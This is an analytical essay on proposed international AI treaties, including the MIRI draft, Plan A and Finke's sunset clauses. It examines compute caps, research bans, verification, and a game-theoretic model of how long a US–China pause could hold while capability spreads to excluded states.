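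Distillation into small models would not require permission. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. One pass over the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used would train a 32-billion-parameter model with about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the reporting threshold. A health ministry could use distillation to teach a small model a new skill, provided it had a stronger model to train it with.

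The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- ways to train outside monitored data centres or get around the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the treaty body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would have to monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could fund, supervise, teach or publish. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal, and the treaty body could exempt some of those uses from the compute cap.

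No article of the draft treaty explicitly bans open-weight release. A company could apparently publish a model it had trained legally, and the owner of a closed model from before the treaty could publish that too. This is inferred from the lack of any provision on such releases, and the treaty body might interpret the general ban on activities that advance towards superintelligence as covering them. The draft would prevent better open models mainly by stopping anyone from training them.

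The version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would give smaller states more influence. A council of 15 would decide most matters by majority, with ten members elected to represent the world's regions, whereas the paper's council starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto. If the treaty agency didn't answer a request to train within 30 days, the developer could normally go ahead.

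The website version is stricter about research, however. Its Article VIII covers any improvement in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", so it would apply to a Kenyan engineer who found a cheaper way to run an old model.

### Plan A would publish the research and lock up the weights

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, released a different proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China would slow AI development together and verify each other's compliance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

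Companies would have to immediately publish nearly all their methods, code and experiments. The weights of frontier models would stay in secured data centres, where even the developers could not look at them. Information could leave the research sites at only about one megabyte a second, through a channel that everybody could read. Smuggling out a trillion-parameter model would take up the whole channel for nearly 12 days.

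| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Forbidden | Allowed, at a pace the governments agree on |
| New training methods | Nobody may develop, teach or publish the prohibited kind | Public at once, unless governments ban that line of research |
| Weights of new frontier models | Nobody may train such models | Must stay in secured data centres |
| Use by the public | Existing models | The newest models, as a service |
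| Who sets the rules | The United States and China | The United States and China agree on limits, and each country regulates its own companies |

The main reason to publish research is that outsiders could then check it. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one of its evaluators explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* that evaluators now have to justify in advance every fact they want to publish. With open research, rival companies could see a dangerous practice and object at once. Companies would also gain less from racing to find a method that rivals could read about the same day.

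Hidden projects could also read openly published research. The AI Futures Project makes a very rough guess that two-thirds of new methods would leak to such projects under full openness, compared with about 14% if researchers had to stay inside the data centres. It accepts the leaks because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* similarly suggests that better safety decisions might be worth giving up several years of slowdown.

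Plan A would do more for excluded states than the MIRI draft would. Anyone could pay to run experiments on the newest models, so a researcher in Nairobi could in principle do the same work as one in San Francisco. But the governments would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as those that depend on huge libraries of practice tasks or specially matched hardware. An excluded state could read about the advances but would be unable to repeat many of them.

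The plan also depends on governments agreeing about which research to ban. In its scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. Everyone can see the result, and governments disagree over whether to allow it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such a dispute. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan's creators give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Full openness would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead, and METR's evaluator expects a more limited system of outside audits instead.

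### Models that are already public

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that, as of mid-2025, had been trained with more compute than their cap allows. They concede that nobody can stop people from using those with public weights. Their limit on further training is meant to keep people from improving these models much.

The draft would also give inspectors some control over the computers that run the largest models, by requiring any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory to sit in a declared, monitored site. The eight Huawei chips in the earlier example have 1,152 gigabytes, so the rule would not cover them. A university could run a model of two trillion parameters outside a monitored site only if it compressed the model and accepted some loss of quality. The monitoring is supposed to distinguish training from ordinary use, so the university could still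 run the uncompressed model in a monitored site.

A treaty meant to prevent the use of a model would therefore have to apply before its release. It could stop the training, require secure storage, or require a licence for publication. China's draft controls would require licences at national level. A licence requirement would be fairly easy to enforce against an identifiable company with an office. Once the weights were released, a government could make a hosting site remove them but couldn't find every copy.

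A publishing ban would change less for American companies, which already keep most of their methods secret, than for DeepSeek, which still explains its models in detail. An excluded state would lose one of its better sources of technical information. American companies used to publish more. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and Google published results on how models improve with scale in 2022. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, calls for American companies to return to such openness.

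### Watching the researchers

Research is harder to inspect than chips because a new method may exist only in someone's head. Under the MIRI draft, each government would set up an agency that knew the researchers in related fields and punished forbidden work. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do such research and keep track of where they worked. Some organisations would have permanent auditors, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Article IX of the website version adds monitoring of researchers' whereabouts.

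The treaty body would also test the mid-sized models it had allowed. If models trained with the same compute kept getting better, the body would know that research was continuing somewhere.

The best argument that a treaty could work is that few people can build a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and think the essential group is probably in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget. The companies that publish their models are no bigger. The papers on three Chinese open models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, list 544 contributors in total.

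Those numbers make it plausible that governments could stop the next DeepSeek. They are much weaker evidence that governments could stop a new idea, because tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could explore a different approach unnoticed. They hope that most researchers will obey the law and that the loss of money and respectability will deter many of the rest. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. From 1994 an international centre funded former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

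### Legal obstacles

In the United States, a ban on publishing would probably end up in court. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the secrecy rule violates the First Amendment.

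The law on software is not much clearer. In *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Model weights are billions of numbers that no human can read as an argument, so a court might protect them less than it protects code or a research paper. A ban on releasing weights might be upheld even though a ban on teaching or publishing was struck down. A treaty would not remove the problem, because it can't override the US Constitution.

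Plan A's compulsory openness would face a different legal challenge, probably from companies demanding compensation for their trade secrets. This too is an inference, since no court has considered the proposal.

### States outside the treaty

A ban needs wide membership because a single publisher can supply the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

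Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to a state that stayed out. That state could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but members could end that too. If it kept building dangerous AI, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

The chip ban would work slowly against a country that already had many chips. With 1,000 H100s, a developer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. By Epoch AI's customs-based estimates, the United States and China have bought about 82% of the AI compute sold since 2022, and the other 18% is more than enough for many runs of that size. If France or the United Arab Emirates refused to sign, it could therefore keep publishing open models for some time.

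### The case for preparing instead

In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, argued against relying on non-proliferation. She argued that because the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, governments would need ever more intrusive controls to keep it from spreading. She proposes that they use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability to prepare. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer", an idea close to Heim and Pilz's critical period. A government that expects AI to make it easier to design pathogens, for example, could use the delay to improve screening of DNA orders and detection of outbreaks.

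The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, also from 2025. They argue that limiting advanced AI to a few approved developers would be very hard to enforce and would create new dangers. If a whole society depended on a few models, a flaw in one could affect everyone, and a small group would have great power. They would put defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters and secure accounts, which work against fraudulent emails whichever model wrote them. They also expect AI to change society slowly enough for institutions to adjust.

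Others look for a middle position. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness for advanced models, so that developers would publish weights where society could manage the risks. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, credits open-weight models with preventing a concentration of power but adds that they require strong defences against misuse.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, likely including biological weapons, will remain cheap and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, as it may in computer security, attackers could have the advantage for a time. They add that a superintelligent system might invent dangers nobody had prepared for, and that one such failure could end humanity.

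Recent evidence from hacking supports parts of both arguments. The five months between Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the comparable open model GLM-5.3 were a useful buffer, but very little time for a hospital to replace old software. A compute treaty would lengthen that buffer, which is compatible with Toner's argument provided that governments use the extra time.

The resilience case is more convincing against some dangers than others. Better filters and faster patching help against criminals who download a model, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that open tools help defenders too. But these measures would do little against an AI system that nobody could control, which is the main thing the MIRI draft is meant to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such systems will arrive soon.

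### What poorer states would lose

Poorer states rely most on free models and published methods. The MIRI draft would leave them the existing models but stop the supply of better ones. Its ban on teaching and publishing prohibited methods would also cause their researchers to fall out of practice. When the restrictions ended, the incumbents would still have people who had built frontier models, while an excluded state might have none.

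Supporters of the draft can reply that members could, in return, own chips and run today's AI under supervision, which non-members could not, and that the exemptions for medicine and similar uses cover much of what a poor country needs from AI. This reply is convincing for health and farming but much less so for outsourcing, where a country's rank matters too.

The resilience alternative also disadvantages poor states, because a buffer of a few months helps only countries that can build defences in that time. American banks might manage it, but Ethiopian banks probably would not, even though the new attack tools would reach criminals in both countries on the same day. Toner's approach would treat poorer states fairly only if richer ones helped pay for their defences.

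### How a ban changes the value of a sunset

A treaty that blocked the spread of AI capability would take away the excluded state's fallback, so the promised sunset would have to make up for the whole loss.

In the earlier example, refusing was worth 2.70 to a state that expected diffusion in year 8. Now suppose that a treaty blocks diffusion for members and non-members, so that refusing is worth nothing. The state will then sign even if it expects to be cheated. But it is better off than it would have been without the treaty only if p, the chance that the incumbents keep their word, is above 0.73, the same threshold as for a state that had dismantled its AI industry. If it thinks p is a third, signing is worth 1.23 to it, compared with 2.70 without the treaty. A state that expected diffusion in year 4 would lose even if the promise were certain to be kept, since it would give up 4.02 to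 get 3.68.

So a successful ban could make it easier to get states to sign, but harder to justify the bargain. States that signed because they had no alternative would also have reason to cheat or leave whenever they saw a chance. But the example covers only access to AI. A government that believed superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the figure Scher and colleagues use, would sign regardless of what it thought of the sunset.

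The MIRI draft offers excluded states a weak promise as compensation for this loss. The agreement has no end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions could end once researchers have a record of solving safety problems over several years, experts agree that the methods work, and the world has strong controls on misuse and proliferation. They also mention a globally monitored AI project. An excluded state might therefore wait decades and then get a share in a supervised project, without the right to train its own models.

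The United States and China would both have to agree that the conditions for ending the restrictions had been met, so either could prolong them alone. All members could attend a review every three years, but the two powers would not have to adopt proposals made there. Leaving would not solve this, because a departing state would have to surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or make them unusable.

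Incumbents who wanted a ban of this kind would have to offer more at the start. Since the draft doesn't forbid publication, they could release the weights of some models they already had when the treaty took effect. Excluded states would then get much of the benefit on the day they signed, and nobody could take it back. The incumbents might refuse because they could no longer withhold those models from a state that broke the rules.

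Plan A would rely less on a distant promise, because the newest models would stay on sale throughout the slowdown. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises Kokotajlo's aim as spreading AI broadly while slowing its development. But the weights would stay in data centres controlled by other countries. Unless the deal guaranteed access, an excluded state could lose it as suddenly as India lost Anthropic's models in June 2026.

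## How long could an agreement hold while capability keeps spreading?

A promise to end restrictions in year ten is worthless if the agreement fails in year two. In the earlier formula, s is the chance that the agreement still stands on the sunset date. Diffusion can lower s because a member may become able to catch up in secret, or a country that never signed may catch up openly.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled the danger from inside in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper from November 2026. Finke deals more with the danger from outside. Neither discusses what a sunset is worth to an excluded state, so the conclusions here on that question are inferences.

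### Catching a leader that has stopped

Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower. It begins when AI can do all the work of a machine-learning engineer, which is further than many current agreements or talks assume. The follower advances by its own research and by learning from the leader. While the leader stands still, the follower's monthly progress is

a + δ × G

where a is what its own research adds, G is the remaining capability gap, and δ is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. As G shrinks, so does the help from diffusion. The follower draws level after

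T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months, with G measured on the day the leader stops.

If the follower's own research closes 3.4% of the original gap each month and diffusion closes 13.3% of whatever gap is left, the follower starts out closing 16.7% a month, a pace that would eliminate the gap in six months. But diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. After six months, about 69% of the gap has closed and diffusion closes only about 4% of the original gap a month, so the remaining 31% takes another six months. A lead that would last six months at the starting pace therefore lasts a year.

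That formula holds *a* constant, but in Gan's full model the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and better AI. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. The follower again needs 12 months.

The 12 months are an assumption, however. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Gan assumed a six-month lead and a one-year catch-up, then calculated the share of the follower's progress that diffusion would have to supply, which nobody has measured. In the simpler formula, with the same one-year catch-up, that share is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

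### Why the time to respond shrinks

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep buying chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year, because four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. A country that starts a secret programme in month 12 of the pause therefore has twice the research capacity it had at the start. It would catch the paused leader in 8.6 months instead of 12, or in 5.7 months if it started in month 24. Catch-up time falls by less than half each year because extra chips speed up the follower's research but not diffusion.

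The *response window* is the time the leader has to discover the follower's secret programme and restart its own before being overtaken. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to find cheating in time, which costs more money.

Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to take part. In the example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. The payoffs rest on assumptions about the value of survival, the value of controlling advanced AI, the cost of development and the risk of catastrophe, which is 10% if both pause and 40% if both race.

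A country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if it escapes detection, but only 1.0, the same as from racing, if inspectors catch it in time. Once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, cheating is no better on average than complying, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the payoff from complying. With a 12-month window, inspectors reach that chance if they would take about 31 months on average to find a secret programme. Inspections at that level take away 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains from pausing instead of racing.

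The cost rises as the window shrinks. When the window falls to 6.9 months, monitoring uses up the whole gain, and neither country has a reason to continue. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months.

The two countries could extend cooperation to month 25.5 by also committing to the same amount of safety research and verifying it, which would make pausing safer and more valuable. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts at least to month 31.8, where the model stops applying. After that point in the example's three-year pause, a country that cheated would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

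Even while the agreement holds, it is not very safe. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret programme would succeed 68% of the time, and countries hold back because of how much they would lose if caught. By a calculation on Gan's figures, monitoring would be too expensive from the first day for a government that insisted on a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time.

### How far to trust the dates

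Gan calls 18.9 months a conditional boundary, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code. The values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The table shows how far the date moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
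|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| AI progress at full speed would take twice as long | 19.1 |
| Each country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader expects 55% of control after a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The leader's own cheating also gets easier as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
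| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never starts |

The last two rows matter most when capability is reported to be spreading. In both, the follower is still six months behind but relies more on its own research, whose contribution doesn't fade as the gap closes. With the leader's compute, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So a rival that mainly copies is easier to make a deal with than one that can do its own research. If chips and research skill spread to the follower before the pause, the agreement will be shorter, even if the measured lag has not changed. Plan A, as 80,000 Hours describes it, aims to let companies in several countries reach similar levels, which would also shorten the agreement.

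Under the original definition, two countries with equal capability have no window for cooperation, because any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. Gan instead asks how big a lead would be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, no agreement could start, but if a decisive lead took 12 months of such progress, cooperation would last 12.4 months.

The most damaging test replaces the example's milder estimates of catastrophe with the model's own, which put the risk from racing at 80%. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than race, so its threat to restart isn't believable and monitoring doesn't deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 10.4. If racing carries a 28% risk instead, the threat works from the start, but the countries gain so little by pausing that they stop cooperating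 almost immediately.

Gan's assumption about the cost of monitoring is the one most likely to be too pessimistic. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, report that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that verification hardware might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. A one-gigawatt site typically costs $29 billion, according to Epoch AI (2025), so the hardware would add at most about $290 million per site. That seems unlikely to use up more than half of what a great power gains by avoiding a dangerous race, as monitoring does from the start in Gan's example. But monitoring also carries a security risk that Gan leaves out, because inspectors who can rule out cheating may also learn things a rival could use in war.

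Compute growth is the other assumption that most affects the date, and Gan's figure is close to the recent pace. Tech Jacks Solutions cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. In the model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so it would stay at 12 months if a treaty also stopped both countries from adding chips. Outside the model, a country could also shorten the window by learning to train with less compute during the pause.

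### How treaties have ended

Finke looked at how arms-control and environmental agreements end, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None of them sets criteria that would void the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave.

Several of the agreements ended or lost important members. Under the naval treaty, any member could give notice after about 14 years, which would end the treaty for everyone within two years, and Japan gave notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, 30 years after signing it, because it wanted to build the defences that the treaty forbade. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members don't recognise its departure. Russia suspended its part in New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, before the treaty expired.

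Ending an agreement on a set date has much better precedent than ending it when a condition is met. START, an earlier nuclear treaty, ran for 15 years with the option of five more. A sunset that takes effect when "AI is safe enough" would be new, and the members would have to agree on whether AI had met that standard. But a set date arrives whether or not the danger has passed. Finke adds that a known date lets companies prepare for a burst of development and lets lobbyists plan their campaigns around it.

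Finke recommends combining the two. The limits would first run for five years, while the members set up a new organisation to propose conditions for loosening them. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

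Those terms guarantee a decision in year five, but not an end to the restrictions. If the members accept the organisation's conditions, the cap on training rises in stages as AI meets them, and nobody can know how long that will take. A state that had not signed would have no vote on the conditions. The earlier bargaining example, which promises the excluded state full access after five years, is therefore more generous than Finke's proposal.

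### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a member leave because of extraordinary events, mainly so that it could respond if an outsider caught up. The proposed notice period is four months. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them, while the members need enough time to stay ahead. The fastest planned build time for a gigawatt-scale site was 12 months, and the fastest buildout of a frontier data centre so far took about four.

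Other figures suggest that outsiders would usually be slower. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the large American sites on Epoch AI's map take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Members who spotted the construction early would have plenty of time to give notice and restart.

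This reasoning assumes a high cap, though, one at which a training run needs about a whole frontier data centre. Under the MIRI draft's much lower cap, a country with 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in under two weeks without building anything, and its rivals might not find out until afterwards. Finke accepts that the notice period would have to change if building got faster at the smallest scale the agreement restricts.

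Four months is also a long time to wait if a fellow member is cheating. In Gan's example, each month of delay before a country can restart makes the agreement end about four months sooner. The pattern in Gan's tables suggests that if a member had to wait out Finke's full notice period before responding to a cheat, cooperation would last only until about month 4. An agreement would need a separate, much faster procedure for proven cheating.

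Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not keep everyone in. International law lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke suggests that one likely example is an outsider gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members have. But the rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee. Everyone negotiating an AI treaty today expects capability to spread, so a government might struggle to claim that it had not foreseen this, though it might leave anyway.

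### How long a credible sunset could be

Gan's figures allow a rough estimate, which the paper does not make, of the longest pause that two rivals would keep to throughout. In the three-year example, the dangerous period runs from month 18.9, when monitoring becomes too expensive, to month 31.8, when a rival that cheats no longer has time to catch up before the scheduled restart. A pause of about 26 months would have no dangerous period, because only 6.9 months would remain at month 18.9, just as long as a cheating rival would then need to catch up. This assumes that neither rival would cheat for a head start too small to overtake the leader.

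The longest pause would be about 31 months with matched safety research, and a little over three years with monitoring at half the cost. Plan A includes a five-year pause, which is longer than all of these. *AI 2040* describes the whole plan as delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and ten years is far longer than any of them. Scher and colleagues would delay it until we learn how to build it safely.

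These estimates are probably too short for an agreement with good verification. Rivals kept the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for three decades, and Gan notes that countries may find it easier to cooperate if they expect to renew an agreement repeatedly, which Gan's model leaves out. AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could gain years and potentially decades. It does not calculate the cost of monitoring or when a member would prefer to cheat, so its estimate is no firmer than Gan's.

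Short terms with renewals look like the safest design for an excluded state. It would learn within a few years whether the incumbents keep their word, and would risk less if they did not. Each renewal may be harder than the last, because the members' compute would have kept growing and the window would be shorter every time. An agreement with a constant 10% chance of collapsing each year would have a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. On Gan's reasoning the yearly risk rises, so a later date is worth even less than it would be at a constant 10%.

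### What collapse leaves for everyone else

If the agreement collapsed, excluded states might be free of its restrictions years before the sunset, but they would not get what the sunset promised. The incumbents would still have the chips they gathered during the pause, and AI Futures Project warns that this unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolves. In Gan's example, the leader restarts after three years and needs 3.6 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 18 months if it had never paused. A country that had spent those years without a large data centre could not build one in 3.6 months.

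The same thing could happen on the sunset date, when an excluded state would gain the right to train just as the incumbents were best placed to pull away. To be worth much, the promise would have to let the state build its data centre and train its engineers before the restrictions ended, or limit how fast the incumbents could restart.

The model has no third country, but its formula suggests which excluded states the incumbents would worry about. If the follower in the first example did only a tenth as much research of its own, with the same gap and rate of diffusion, it would need about 28 months to catch a halted leader instead of 12, because it would have little research of its own to close the last part of the gap. Most excluded states have fewer resources than that and start further behind, so they would hardly affect the two powers' calculations.

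Power and money also limit which countries could pose a threat. Epoch AI points out that only a few countries have enough electricity for several gigawatt-scale sites. Thirty gigawatts would be 2.5% of China's average load and 90% of Britain's. One gigawatt is about 3% of Britain's, which is manageable, so Britain or France could pose the threat Finke has in mind if they had the chips, but Ethiopia could not.

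Incumbents therefore have good reason to bring in the few capable outsiders. Finke expects members to press other states to sign, and he would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. Plan A would start with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. France could ask for a short term and a vote on the conditions, since its refusal to join could help end the agreement.

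Incumbents could also protect the agreement by slowing diffusion. In Gan's model, halving the follower's rate of learning from the leader would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth rate of its research capacity would add 1.3 months. The incumbents would also worry that one of the two powers might hide a secret programme on chips outside the agreement, so states that had never planned to build frontier AI could face inspections or lose access to chips. These measures would raise s, the chance that the agreement survives to its sunset, but they would leave an excluded state with less in the meantime and less reason to believe the incumbents.
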